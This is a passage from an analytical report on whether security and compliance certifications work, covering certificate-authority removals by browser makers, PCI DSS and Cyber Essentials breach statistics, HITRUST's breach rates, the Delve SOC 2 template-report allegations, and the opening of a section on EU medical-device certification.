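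Outsiders can use Certificate Transparency logs to find certificates that a site's owner never requested, and certificates with missing or incorrect fields. Large CAs have lost their place in the root stores over both kinds of evidence. But someone has to check the logs, which don't stop a CA from issuing a forged certificate or show whether it checked an applicant properly.

### Symantec and Entrust

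In September 2015, Google found an EV certificate for google.com in the logs, though it had not requested one. It came from Thawte, a brand of Symantec, then one of the world's largest CAs. Symantec said employees had made it during testing and reported 23 such certificates. Google's engineers quickly found more in the logs, and Symantec then counted another 164 for other organisations' addresses and 2,458 for addresses nobody had registered. Google ordered Symantec to log every new certificate from June 2016 onward.

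In January 2017 the researcher Andrew Ayer used the logs to find another batch of misissued Symantec certificates. The inquiry led to partner firms that checked applicants for Symantec. Ryan Sleevi, a Google engineer, wrote that March that Symantec had misissued at least 30,000 certificates over several years. Symantec called this exaggerated and said that only 127 were faulty and none had harmed consumers. The figures differed because Google included certificates from partners whose checks it no longer trusted, whether or not each one contained an error.

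Chrome phased out trust in Symantec's existing certificates, finishing in October 2018. Symantec meanwhile sold the business to a competitor, DigiCert. Mozilla had removed DigiNotar in days, but Symantec had so many customers that an abrupt removal would have broken a large part of the web. Browser makers can remove a large certificate authority, but they have to give its customers time to switch to another.

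Entrust lost browsers' trust over apparently smaller matters. By early 2024 it had issued more than 26,000 EV certificates without a link that the rules required. It kept issuing them after it learned of the fault, and was slow to cancel them. That June Google cited six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve, and in November Chrome stopped accepting new Entrust certificates. Existing ones remained valid until they expired. Chrome dated certificates by their timestamps in the public logs, so Entrust could not avoid the cut-off by backdating them. Mozilla also withdrew trust, and Entrust sold its certificate business to Sectigo in 2025.

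Nobody showed that the missing links endangered any user. Browser makers treat a CA's handling of small errors as a sign of how it would handle a large one, which seems reasonable after DigiNotar's six weeks of silence. But public logs make formal errors much easier to find than a weak password on a CA's server, so browser makers may be punishing some errors because they are the easiest to see.

### Removals and rule changes in 2025 and 2026

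Google took the same approach to two smaller CAs, Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. It requires each CA to offer Chrome users value "that exceeds the risk of their continued inclusion", and in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) it announced that it had lost confidence in both. Chrome stopped trusting certificates they issued after 31 July 2025. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025) treated the removals as another example of CAs failing to learn from earlier cases.

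Other removals in this period followed general rules and were not punishments. Mozilla's *CA/Root CA Lifecycles* sets a 15-year limit on the keys at the top of a chain. Under its transition schedule, keys from before 2006 stopped being trusted for websites in April 2025, and keys from 2006 and 2007 in April 2026. Google now wants CAs to keep website certificates in a separate chain from those for email or software. DigiCert's *Google Chrome Root Removal* warned customers that Chrome would drop three of its roots on 1 July 2026 under this rule. According to DigiCert, Google will also limit each CA to two active roots for websites from September 2027.

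In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum voted to shorten the maximum life of certificates. It fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and will fall to 100 in 2027 and 47 in 2029, according to The Machine Herald (2026). A shorter life makes a stolen or forged certificate useless sooner, even if nobody cancels it. The gain can be small, however. Fox-IT dated the Google forgery to 10 July 2011, so under a 47-day limit it would have expired on 26 August, only three days before DigiNotar cancelled it.

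### Who holds the browser makers to account?

When Mozilla removed DigiNotar, a reader named Ken Dawber objected that Mozilla had acted as "judge, jury and executioner". DigiNotar had no hearing before an outside body, and the removal hurt customers who had done nothing wrong. Dawber wanted outsiders to judge such cases and a competent authority to run the certificate authority in the meantime.

Daniel Veditz of Mozilla replied that nobody could block only the forgeries, because nobody knew how many there were, and that leaving DigiNotar in place would endanger far more people than removing it. He added that no CA has a right to a place in Mozilla's products, and that users who disagreed could choose another browser.

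His argument about the danger is convincing for DigiNotar, where attackers were already intercepting traffic, but weaker for Entrust or Netlock, where there was time for an outside review. The point about choice is much less convincing now that Chrome is by far the most widely used browser, because a shop whose CA loses Chrome's trust can't ask its customers to use another browser. Google also runs its own CA, so it helps decide whether its competitors stay in business.

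Voting in the Forum is only a partial check. In 2019 CAs voted down a Google proposal to cut the maximum life of certificates from about 27 months to 13. A few months later Apple announced that Safari would reject new certificates lasting more than 13 months, and the limit became the industry's rule anyway. When the Forum voted on the 47-day schedule in 2025, no CA voted against it, perhaps because they had learned that opposition was futile. But the CAs had commercial reasons to resist. Odds & Todds' *The 47-Day Certificate Ultimatum* describes them as a cartel that sold websites overpriced protection until browser makers broke it up.

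Browser makers conduct much of this in public. When Google told the Spanish CA Firmaprofesional in July 2026 that some of its certificates broke the rule on separate chains, a user named clopez (2026) filed an incident report, *Firmaprofesional*, on Mozilla's public bug tracker. The Chrome Root Program's *Moving Forward, Together* lists ideas for future rules and notes that comments from CAs helped shape one on the maximum age of roots. This openness lets outsiders see whether Google treats its competitors fairly, but it doesn't give CAs an independent body to appeal to.

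*F-PKI* proposes a less drastic measure than removing a CA. A user or browser maker could mark certain CAs as highly trusted for certain websites, and the browser would reject any certificate that conflicted with one from those CAs. Other CAs could stay in business but could not endanger those sites.

The European Union's revised rules on digital identity, adopted in 2024, require browsers to recognise website certificates from CAs that member states have approved. *OpenID for European Digital Identity* (2026) recounts that critics warned this would replace browser makers' security expertise, and that lawmakers added an amendment to protect browser makers' freedom to ensure web security. State approval also has a mixed record. The Dutch telecommunications regulator had registered DigiNotar for its legally binding electronic signatures, and ended the registration only after browser makers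 had acted against the company. The new EU rules also require browsers to show who holds a certificate, a display much like the EV indicator that Chrome's users had ignored.

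## Payment-card and small-business security rules: do certified firms suffer fewer breaches?

Few shops can do without card payments, so card networks such as Visa and Mastercard have much the same power over shops that browser makers have over certificate authorities. The networks use this power to impose a private security standard on every business that handles card data. Breaches are easier to count than broken privacy promises, so security standards should offer better evidence than privacy seals about whether certification reduces harm. However, most published figures compare certified firms with others that differ from them in many ways.

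### How the card networks enforce PCI DSS

Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB each ran their own security programme until they agreed on the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), first released in 2004. Its 12 main requirements include maintaining firewalls, encrypting card data sent over public networks and testing systems regularly. In 2006 the five networks founded the PCI Security Standards Council to manage the standard.

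The Council takes no part in enforcement. Verizon's *The history of PCI compliance* explains that shops accept the standard in their contracts with payment processors and card networks. A business that doesn't comply risks penalties and, according to Manatt's *PCI DSS and Card Brands*, can lose the ability to take cards. Small shops usually fill in a questionnaire about their own security, while the largest firms choose and pay an outside assessor from a list of approved companies.

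Some US states wrote parts of PCI DSS into law. In 2007 Minnesota banned businesses from keeping certain card data after a purchase, which PCI DSS already prohibited. In 2009 Nevada required businesses that accept cards to comply with PCI DSS. A 2010 Washington law made large businesses and processors pay banks for replacing cards if their carelessness led to a breach, but exempted any firm that had passed an assessment in the year before the breach. Nobody could later revoke the assessment for this purpose, so a firm stayed exempt even if the assessor had been wrong.

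### Heartland and Target

Heartland Payment Systems passed card transactions from more than 250,000 merchants to the card networks. In late 2007, intruders broke in through a web form using SQL injection, which means entering database commands that the server then runs. *Heartland Payment Systems* (Cheney, 2010), which draws on a workshop with the company's chief executive, Robert Carr, reports that the form led only to the corporate network. The intruders spent almost six months getting from there into the separate payment network, where they installed software that copied card details in transit.

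An assessor found Heartland compliant in April 2008, when intruders were probably already in its corporate network. Heartland disclosed the breach in January 2009. Visa then removed the company from its list of compliant processors and put it on probation (*Visa puts Heartland on probation over breach*, 2009). Visa relisted it in May after a new assessment, and Heartland later agreed to pay up to $60 million to banks that had issued Visa cards.

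Fox Rothschild's *Heartland Reestablishes PCI Compliance* (2009) reported that Heartland had fallen out of compliance after the April audit. But the faulty code was about eight years old, and assessors had passed the company several times while it was in place. Carr had an obvious interest in pointing this out, though the age of the code supports him. The assessors may have overlooked the flaw or treated the corporate network as outside the audit's scope. Carr later advised other companies to give their auditors a wide scope.

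Attackers breached Target, an American retail chain, by a similar route in November 2013. They entered its network with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor, then reached the checkout terminals and took the details of 40 million cards. Target's chief executive said the company had passed its PCI assessment that September.

### Was no breached firm compliant?

In response to such cases, Visa said in a written statement that reviews of past breaches had found no firm in full compliance at the time of the breach (quoted in Dissent, 2009, *Pointer*, a post on the blog DataBreaches.net). If true, this could be strong evidence for PCI DSS or no evidence at all, depending on how investigators decide that a firm was not compliant.

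PCI DSS requires firms to protect their systems against known kinds of attack, so investigators who find that a known attack succeeded can nearly always name a requirement that the firm broke. If they count the breach itself as proof of non-compliance, Visa's statement would be true even if the standard were useless. The blog post *Three processors breached all claim to have been compliant* (2009) describes asking the Council whether a firm could ever count as compliant if its firewall failed to protect card data. By late March, the Council had sent only an automatic acknowledgement.

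Investigators also search harder after a breach than assessors do before one. The 12 requirements break down into more than 200 detailed ones, and a firm that misses any of them is not fully compliant.

Verizon, a telecommunications company, both assesses firms and investigates breaches. Its 2017 report found that none of the breached firms it had investigated was fully compliant at the time, whereas 55.4% of the firms it assessed in 2016 had passed an interim assessment. How strongly this suggests that compliance protects firms depends on how strict the investigators were. If breaches struck compliant and non-compliant firms equally often, and investigators would have passed 55.4% of firms without a breach, the chance that they would find all of ten breached firms non-compliant would be 0.446¹⁰, or about 0.03%. But if they searched so thoroughly that they would have found a fault at 95%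 of those firms without a breach, the chance would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

Visa's claim would be a real finding if the same people had examined breached and unbreached firms in the same way, without knowing which were which. Verizon came a little closer by comparing the two groups, and reported that breached firms did worse on 10 of the 12 main requirements. But the breached firms were still examined through investigations and the others through ordinary assessments.

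Even if Visa was right, its defense of the standard makes the certificate less credible. A bank that looked up Heartland on Visa's list in 2008 would have seen it listed as compliant, and could not have known that investigators would later conclude it was not.

### How long firms stay compliant

Verizon's reports support the claim that many firms let their security lapse between annual assessments. Verizon (2015) reported that nearly 80% of businesses failed their interim assessment, down from about 89% the year before. The pass rate peaked at 55.4% in 2016, then fell three years in a row to 27.9% in 2019, according to Security Management's *Payment Problems*.

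Verizon's figures come from assessors' reports, not a random sample, so they are not estimates for all shops. A firm also fails if it misses a single control, even a minor one. Still, the figures suggest that many firms with a current certificate do not fully meet the standard on a given day. According to Digital Transactions, Verizon described an assessment as a snapshot that covers only the sites, devices and systems the assessor checked.

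### Cyber Essentials and its five controls

Cyber Essentials, launched in Britain in June 2014, is aimed at simpler attacks and is within reach of much smaller firms. It is a hybrid, since the government owns the scheme but a private company, IASME, runs it through more than 340 certifiers. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the UK technology department, lists its five technical controls:

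- firewalls that limit what people can reach from the internet
- secure settings on computers and network devices
- user accounts that give people only the access they need
- protection against malware
- prompt installation of security updates

To get the basic Cyber Essentials certificate, a firm completes an online questionnaire, which a board member signs and an assessor reviews. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent technical tests. Both certificates last a year. The number of live certificates reached 54,678 in October 2025, and government purchasing explains much of the growth. The main reason firms most often gave for first getting certified was that government contracts required it (35%).

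The government often cites a finding from *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (Such, Vidler and colleagues, 2015) that the controls deal with 99% of vulnerabilities that attackers can exploit over the internet. A later article about the work, *Basic Cyber Hygiene* (Such, Ciholas and colleagues), gives a more detailed breakdown. The researchers drew 200 vulnerabilities at random from a public database and studied the systems of four small firms. Of the 137 vulnerabilities that applied to at least one firm, they judged that the controls would fully mitigate 69.3%, partly mitigate 29.2% and leave 1.5% unmitigated. The 99% apparently combines full and partial mitigation. In 38 of the 40 partial cases, a firm would stay exposed until the vendor released a fix.

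In this test, two researchers independently judged what would happen if a firm followed the guidelines almost perfectly. They did not attack the firms, and they left out phishing, which ICAEW's *Phishing most prevalent cyber attack confirms UK survey* reports as the most common attack on British businesses. The study gives good reason to think the controls would stop many simple attacks, but it does not show that certified firms apply them. CIR Magazine's *Cyber Essentials at 10* quotes a critic who points out that assessors do not physically verify the answers for the basic certificate.

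DSIT's evaluation, published in October 2024, surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held one. It mostly measured what people believed and did not try to count successful attacks, because these are infrequent and firms may not disclose them. Among certificate holders, 82% were confident that the controls had improved their protection, and 75% had more confidence in certified suppliers. However, organisations that had never been certified reported similarly high confidence in their own security, which the evaluators attributed to overconfidence. Certificate holders also thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls anyway, in which case certification itself changed little, however well the controls work.

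DSIT's survey included 53 organisations that were certified to ISO 27001, the main management-system standard for information security, but not to Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42% said they met only some of the five basic controls.

### The "92% fewer claims" figure

The most striking evidence for Cyber Essentials comes from insurance claims. IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* (2024) reported 92% fewer claims by organisations with the controls in place. An earlier figure, based on claims in 2022, was 80% fewer for certified organisations than for uncertified ones with the same policy. In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a government minister presented the 92% figure as proof that the scheme works.

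Fewer claims among certified firms than among uncertified firms with the same insurance policy is weak evidence that certification prevents breaches. The firms may still differ in size, trade and past incidents. They may also differ in how they got the policy, since many certified firms receive cyber insurance with their certificate at no extra cost. Firms that buy insurance separately may do so because they expect trouble, and firms that get it free may forget to claim. If the comparison included both groups, certified firms could make fewer claims even with identical security.

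In December 2025 a member of parliament asked how many organisations that reported cyber incidents had already adopted Cyber Essentials. The minister Kanishka Narayan replied that the government knew which organisations were certified but had no data on whether they had reported incidents, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cybercrime* (2025). Narayan then cited the 92% figure without saying how many firms or claims it covered. The government had earlier said that it also did not hold data on how many payouts the bundled insurance made, because the insurance was a commercial arrangement.

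### HITRUST's breach rates

HITRUST, an American company that began in healthcare, writes its own security standard, reviews outside assessors' work and issues the certificates. It also publishes breach rates, which few certifiers do. SOC 2, for example, has no central body that collects results from the accountants who issue its reports. HITRUST (2026) reported that 0.38% of its certified environments had a breach in 2025, down from 0.59% in 2024 and 0.64% in 2022. It contrasted its 2025 rate with surveys in which 40% or more of companies had had a breach. HITRUST now promotes its certificate for AI systems as using the same proven method.

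The two figures measure different things. HITRUST counts only breaches inside a "certified environment", which may be one part of a company's systems. It learns of them from clients, assessors' follow-up checks and public sources. In one survey it cites, by the British government, 43% of businesses reported a breach or attack in the past year. That total includes phishing attempts, which 85% of the affected businesses reported, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over 40% of UK Businesses Faced Cybersecurity Breaches in 2024* (2025).

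A rate of 43% is more than 100 times HITRUST's 0.38%. In the following year's British survey, only 1% of businesses reported ransomware, which is less than three times HITRUST's rate. Neither comparison is fair, but together they show that the size of the gap depends on which incidents one counts.

HITRUST also checked the 50 largest healthcare breaches reported to the US government in 2025 and found that none had occurred in a certified environment. This would be strong evidence that certified environments are breached less often if they made up a large part of American healthcare. But if they made up 1% of the places where these breaches could have happened, there would be about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of finding none among the 50 even if certification had no effect.

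### How a gap can appear without any effect

Selection, scope and reporting can together produce a figure like the 92%. Suppose there are 1,000 firms and certification has no effect on breaches. 400 firms are careful and have a 2% chance of a breach each year, while the other 600 are careless and have a 10% chance. If 60% of the careful firms and 10% of the careless ones get certified, the certified group will contain 240 careful firms and 60 careless ones.

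Suppose also that half the breaches at certified firms happen outside the certified system, that the certifier hears of only half the rest, and that a survey picks up every breach at the uncertified firms.

| What the figures include | Certified firms | Uncertified firms |
|---|---|---|
| All breaches | 3.6% | 8.2% |
| For certified firms, only breaches in the certified system | 1.8% | 8.2% |
| For certified firms, only those the certifier hears of | 0.9% | 8.2% |

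Certified firms now appear to suffer 89% fewer breaches, although certification has not prevented any. Selection explains the gap in the first row, and differences in counting explain the rest.

Selection can also make certified firms look worse, as it did with TRUSTe's privacy seal. The *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026), which interviews the same British organisations repeatedly, found that those harmed by an incident were more likely to improve their adherence to all five Cyber Essentials controls afterwards. It also found that 57% of organisations that reported a harmful incident at their first interview reported another at their second, compared with 16% of those that had reported no incident at first. A simple comparison could therefore make useful controls look harmful, because firms that have already been harmed are more likely to adopt them.

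### Studies that could isolate an effect

The best way to separate the effect of certification from the tendency of careful firms to seek it would be to offer certification by lottery. IASME has run a government-funded programme that helped 311 small organisations get Cyber Essentials Plus for free. If a similar programme had more applicants than places, its organisers could choose among them at random and follow both groups. Researchers would have to count incidents in the same way for both groups, across each organisation's whole network. They would also have to keep winners who didn't finish certification in the winning group, because dropping them would again select for careful firms.

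The programme would need to be much larger. If 1% of firms suffer a ransomware attack each year, researchers would need about 4,700 firms in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 0.5%. They would need fewer firms to study a more common outcome. If 5% suffered a serious breach of any kind, about 900 in each group would be enough to detect a fall to 2.5%.

Large customers could run a similar test without denying anyone certification. St James's Place, a wealth manager, requires the advice firms in its network to hold Cyber Essentials Plus. A company introducing such a rule could phase it in, randomly choose which suppliers go first and compare them with those still waiting. Without random selection, researchers could compare changes in incident rates at firms newly subject to a requirement with those at similar firms that are not, provided the two groups had followed the same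 trend beforehand.

Researchers could also compare firms that score just above a HITRUST passing threshold with firms that score just below it, since the two groups should be nearly alike. Because their security would be nearly alike too, the comparison would show the effect of holding the certificate, not of the work done to earn it. Firms can also correct faults to reach the passing score, which would make the two groups less similar.

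Insurers could improve on the 92% figure with data they already have. They could compare certified and uncertified firms of the same size and trade, with similar claims histories and the same cover bought in the same way, and publish the number of firms and claims. This would not rule out hidden differences between the firms, but it would show how much of the gap remains after matching on these factors.

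## SOC 2 reports and the Delve allegations

American software buyers routinely ask vendors for a SOC 2 report. HITRUST publishes breach rates for its clients, but nobody does so for vendors with SOC 2 reports. In March 2026, anonymous customers of the startup Delve, writing as DeepDelver, alleged in *Delve* (2026) that hundreds of SOC 2 reports came from one template that already contained the auditor's findings.

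### What the report covers and who writes it

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), a professional body, introduced System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports in 2011. SOC 1 covers controls that affect customers' financial reporting, and SOC 2 covers controls over customers' data. Only a licensed CPA firm can issue either report.

The AICPA's Trust Services Criteria set goals for a vendor's controls in five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every SOC 2 report covers security. The vendor decides which other categories and which of its systems to include. It also chooses the controls, often with a consultant's help. To meet the same criterion on access, one vendor may review staff accounts every month and another once a year. The auditor has to judge whether the controls suit the criteria, but SOC 2 has no fixed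 list of controls like the five in Cyber Essentials.

A Type I report gives the auditor's opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three to twelve months, so it takes longer and gives a buyer more information. Neither type covers anything outside the chosen systems, controls and dates.

The vendor describes its system and signs a statement that the description is accurate. The auditor has to design the tests, record a result for each control and write the overall opinion. A favourable opinion can still come with a list of failed controls, so a buyer learns much more from the test results than from knowing that a report exists.

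### How it became a condition of sale

The AICPA intended SOC 2 reports for a small audience. They are restricted to specified parties who know enough about the vendor's system to understand them, according to *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* in the AICPA's Journal of Accountancy. But corporate purchasing departments came to demand one from every software supplier. In *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, Chio (2026) describes buyers relaxing and moving on once they have the report. Chio runs a company that sells software for checking vendors, so he has a commercial interest in making this criticism.

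Startups felt the demand most, because a missing report could hold up their first large contract. *While tech week talks AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Scytale, a compliance company, advertised on billboards and a truck during New York Tech Week. Its message was that the reader's prospective customer had just asked for a SOC 2 report the reader didn't have. The advertisement does not mention security problems an audit might find.

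### What compliance automation changed

Dozens of companies now sell software that helps vendors prepare for a SOC 2 audit. It can connect to a vendor's systems and collect evidence automatically, so staff don't have to send the auditor screenshots and spreadsheets. The auditors interviewed by the Journal of Accountancy welcomed this, but they objected to sellers who promised a report within weeks or even hours, and to the pressure those promises put on auditors to cut corners.

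Delve promised DeepDelver's company that the work would take 10 hours instead of hundreds. DeepDelver recalls that Delve first quoted $15,000 for SOC 2. When the company threatened to go to a competitor, Delve cut the price to $6,000 and added an ISO 27001 certificate and a 200-hour penetration test, in which hired experts try to break into a system. DeepDelver later approached one of the certifiers directly and was offered both audits for less than $2,000. At $100 an hour, that would pay for less than 20 hours of work across both audits.

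The automation companies also changed how vendors find an auditor. They can't sign SOC 2 reports themselves, so many refer clients to a network of accounting firms, often small ones. An auditor in such a network may depend on one automation company for most of its clients, and that company wants quick, clean reports. ACCREDIA's warning about certifiers with a single important client applies even more strongly here, because an auditor that displeases the automation company could lose hundreds of clients at once. The pollution-audit experiment in Gujarat suggests that the vendor's freedom to choose its auditor is a problem even without a middleman.

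Accountants had noticed near-identical reports before anyone accused Delve. In the February 2026 article, Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman said that any five reports from some high-volume firms were the same except for the client's logo. Schellman competes with those firms, but O'Brien's description closely matches what DeepDelver alleged the following month.

### The leaked drafts

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve in 2023. Y Combinator, a startup programme, backed the company, and Insight Partners, an investment firm, led its $32 million funding round in July 2025. That December, someone anonymously emailed hundreds of Delve's clients to say that a publicly accessible spreadsheet contained links to their confidential draft audit reports. DeepDelver published an analysis of the drafts on 19 March 2026.

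The leak contained 494 SOC 2 reports. A sentence about an "Endpoint Security Solution" appeared in 493 of them, and a sentence with the same grammatical mistake appeared in 492. Chio and others have since described this as 493 nearly identical reports, but 493 is only the number of reports that share one sentence. Shared descriptions alone could come from a legitimate template.

The 259 Type II reports are harder to explain because, according to DeepDelver, they all contained identical tests and results. They all stated that the auditor could not test the control for deleting departing customers' data because no customer had left during the period. Even if each vendor had a 95% chance of keeping every customer, the chance that all 259 would do so is about two in a million (0.95²⁵⁹). All 259 also reported no security incident and no significant change of personnel. Every report stated that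 the control requiring the vendor to hold cyber insurance could not be tested because there had been no incidents, though an auditor could have asked to see the policy.

Some drafts contained the auditor's opinion and test results before the client had supplied a description of its company. DeepDelver found reports for made-up clients with names such as "sdf", apparently left over from testing the software that produced them. One draft had the audit firm Accorian's name on the cover and the licence number of a different firm, Accorp, under the opinion.

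Because drafts don't prove what an auditor eventually signed, DeepDelver compared some with the final reports, including those of the companies Ziina and Cluely, and reported that only the signatures had changed. If that holds for the rest, the reports were even less informative than the lax certifier's certificates in the earlier example, because an auditor who signs results written in advance passes safe and unsafe vendors equally often.

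DeepDelver alleged that more than 99% of Delve's recent clients used Accorp for SOC 2 or Gradient for ISO 27001, and that both firms worked from India behind American mailbox addresses. An auditor's location does not show whether anyone did the tests. Accorp has denied any affiliation with Delve, according to Development Corporate. DeepDelver treated a third firm, Prescient, differently because Prescient's report on the startup Lovable contained tests specific to that company. The description of Lovable's security still included Delve's standard text, and DeepDelver assumed that Delve had misled Prescient.

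### Delve's explanation

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies that the company issues reports or fakes evidence. It says that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final opinions, and that clients can choose their own auditor. It describes the pre-written board minutes and policies as starting points that clients must revise. It also argues that reports naturally overlap when many clients adopt the same controls, and that the templates came from the auditors.

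This could explain the identical lists of controls and much of the shared description, but not identical findings about what happened at 259 companies. Delve also says the draft report comes before the auditor's tests. That would be harmless if the drafts left the results blank, but the leaked drafts already had them filled in. If auditors supplied a template with the results already in it, they would deserve more of the blame and Delve less, but the reports would be no more informative.

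Delve acknowledges the spreadsheet, the drafts and the use of templates. Kaushik told clients in December that human error had made the spreadsheet public. In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, he says that an attacker bought the product under false pretences and stole the company's data for a smear campaign. Both accounts could be true, and neither changes what the drafts contain. In the same statement, he says that Delve has stopped "any automation that interacts with audit workflows" and removed audit firms that did not meet its standards.

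No one has proven whether the auditors did the tests. Their working papers could settle the question, since an auditor who tested a control should have records of what they examined and when. DeepDelver did not have those papers, and Delve has not published any in response to the allegations.

### What investors, customers and courts did

Customers reacted within days. The day after the post, Scape told its users in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its security controls existed independently of Delve. Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x announced that they were moving to Delve's competitors, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Delve offered its clients free repeat audits and penetration tests, along with letters from auditors that they could show their own customers.

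Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory in early April. Kocalar said the two had "parted ways", while Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, said it had asked Delve to leave over a breakdown of trust, as Hills reported. Insight Partners deleted posts about its investment and later restored the main one, according to Observatorio Global's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator*. These decisions show a loss of confidence in Delve, but they don't establish what its auditors did, because investors can leave a company to protect their own reputations.

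Delve was also sued over a data breach at Mercor, which hires contractors to train AI models. Intruders reached Mercor through LiteLLM, software from BerriAI. One suit names BerriAI, and also Delve on the ground that it had certified BerriAI's compliance with industry standards, according to ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle. Another, which ComplianceHub.Wiki describes, names only Mercor. The first suit connects Delve's work to actual harm, but being sued is not evidence of fault, and a genuine audit might have missed the weakness too.

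No regulator had taken formal action by 4 April, according to Analytics Drift, and Chio still described the allegations as unproven in late May. Responsibility is also divided. Oliver notes in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that state boards govern individual accountants and that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, steps in when public companies are affected. It is less clear who protects a private company that relied on another private company's report.

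### Why buyers did not notice

Copied text is hard to spot without comparing many reports. Because SOC 2 reports are confidential, a buyer usually sees only those of its own suppliers, and different employees may handle each. Researchers found Symantec's faulty website certificates by searching public logs, but nobody outside the audit firms and automation companies could search SOC 2 reports in the same way until the leak made it possible to compare 494 of them.

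Still, a careful reader could have found faults in a single report. The test result for the insurance control did not match the control, and several descriptions mentioned measures that the auditor never tested. One client, Duos Edge, stated that its audit covered all five categories, but DeepDelver found tests only for security. A buyer could have seen this by comparing the statement with the test results.

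Many buyers seem not to have read that far. DeepDelver's company found that quite a few large customers never opened its report and just ticked a box. An employee who has a SOC 2 report on file can show that they followed a prudent procedure, and reading it closely might only delay a purchase that colleagues want. This is close to what Meyer and Rowan described. *The Delve Scandal* (2026), by the American law firm Jackson Lewis, warned companies against treating the report as a box to tick.

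Other customers were stricter and asked DeepDelver's company for its penetration test and risk assessment. It could not honestly provide them, and it lost several deals. So some buyers caught the problem, but they could protect only themselves, because a buyer that rejects a vendor has little reason to tell its competitors why and may have promised to keep the report confidential.

The vendors were best placed to see how their documented practices differed from their actual ones. DeepDelver admits that the company adopted minutes of a board meeting that never took place. It also kept quiet when Delve's software gave customers false answers about the company's security. A vendor that has done this can't easily complain about the auditor without exposing its own conduct.

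### Could peer review have caught it?

Accounting firms that issue SOC 2 reports must have another CPA firm review their work, once every three years according to the AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). The reviewer examines a selection of the firm's audits and its quality control system, then gives a rating of pass, pass with deficiencies or fail.

Rubbinaccio (2026), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, looked up the records of 261 firms that issue SOC 2 reports. He works for Secureframe, which competes with Delve, but the records come from the AICPA's public search page.

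| Peer-review record, March 2026 | Firms |
|---|---|
| Public pass | 193 |
| Review completed, rating hidden | 31 |
| Last review accepted more than three years ago | 17 |
| No completed review | 9 |
| Pass with deficiencies | 7 |
| Fail | 4 |

Most of the firms had passed their reviews, though a pass may be weak evidence that a firm does not use template reports. A reviewer who opens one client's file sees a complete set of tests and results, and cannot tell that the next client's file contains the same ones. A new firm's first review is not due until 18 months after it enrols, and by then it could have signed hundreds of reports. Ratings are confidential by default, so a firm can often keep a bad one from buyers.

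The AICPA has since accepted much of this criticism. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) reports that the AICPA told reviewers in May that reviewing a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. If reviewers see signs of trouble, such as implausibly short timelines, they may now select about five audits by different partners and compare them. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests would count against the firm. AICPA staff also planned to contact the leaders of upcoming reviews early, starting in June, to offer guidance.

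Comparing five reports would almost certainly expose a firm that copied all of them. But if a firm copied only 30% of its reports and did the rest properly, a random sample of five would include at least two copies about 47% of the time. A reviewer could do much better by running every report through software that looks for shared text, as DeepDelver did with the leak. Firms could give reviewers access to the reports without making them public.

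Detection also has to lead to penalties. Oliver points to BF Borgers, an accounting firm that the SEC charged with fabricating audit documentation in a case covering more than 1,500 filings. Inspectors had found deficiencies in 29 of the 30 BF Borgers audits they examined, yet Oliver says the firm faced minimal consequences for years. Those were financial audits of public companies, which get closer official scrutiny than SOC 2 work.

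### The proposed 2027 criteria

In October 2026 the AICPA proposed a revision of the Trust Services Criteria, the first of two changes to SOC 2 that autumn. Umesh (2026) reports in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* that the revision would merge overlapping criteria, drop unneeded ones and add requirements where the AICPA sees gaps. It would also give vendors and auditors new points to consider on AI, including model monitoring, training data, and attempts to manipulate a model through its instructions or corrupt the data it learns from. Comments are open until 15 January 2027. If approved, the criteria would apply to audits starting on or after 31 December 2027, though firms could adopt them earlier. The AICPA also has a joint offering with AIUC, the startup behind AIUC-1.

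Clearer reports could help buyers who read them, and the AI points could prompt an honest auditor to look at risks that the current criteria barely mention. But the criteria cover what controls should achieve, while the weaknesses in the Delve case concern who introduces the auditor, whether anyone does the tests and whether anyone compares the reports. An auditor willing to sign pre-written results could also sign pre-written results about AI.

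The second proposal, in November, addresses the problem more directly. *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that it would update the criteria for describing a vendor's information system, the part of the report where DeepDelver found the shared sentences. Requiring more detail about each vendor's system would make a generic description easier to reject, but it would not give buyers any new evidence that the auditor had checked the description.

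## European medical-device certification and the PIP breast implants

A company that wants to sell breast implants in the European Union must first get a certificate, usually from a private firm that it chooses and pays. Unlike a software vendor's SOC 2 report, this certificate is required by law. In 2010 French inspectors found that a certified manufacturer, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), had been filling implants with unapproved silicone. Patients sued the certifier, and the court records describe what its auditors checked and missed in far more detail than anything published about Delve's auditors.

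### How a device gets its CE mark

A manufacturer puts the CE mark on a product to declare that it meets EU requirements, and can then sell it in every member state. The checks on a medical device depend on its risk. *Medical Device Development Process, and Associated Risks and Legislative Aspects* describes the classes, from class I for low-risk devices to class III for the riskiest. Makers of most class I devices declare compliance themselves. Other devices need a certificate from a notified body, so called because a member state designates it and notifies the European Commission.

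A manufacturer may apply to any notified body in the EU that covers its type of product. *From embodiment to evidence*, a study of patients with failed metal hips, points out that the manufacturer pays the notified body and also compiles the evidence, which it does not have to publish. Surgeons then hear about the device from the manufacturer's sales staff.

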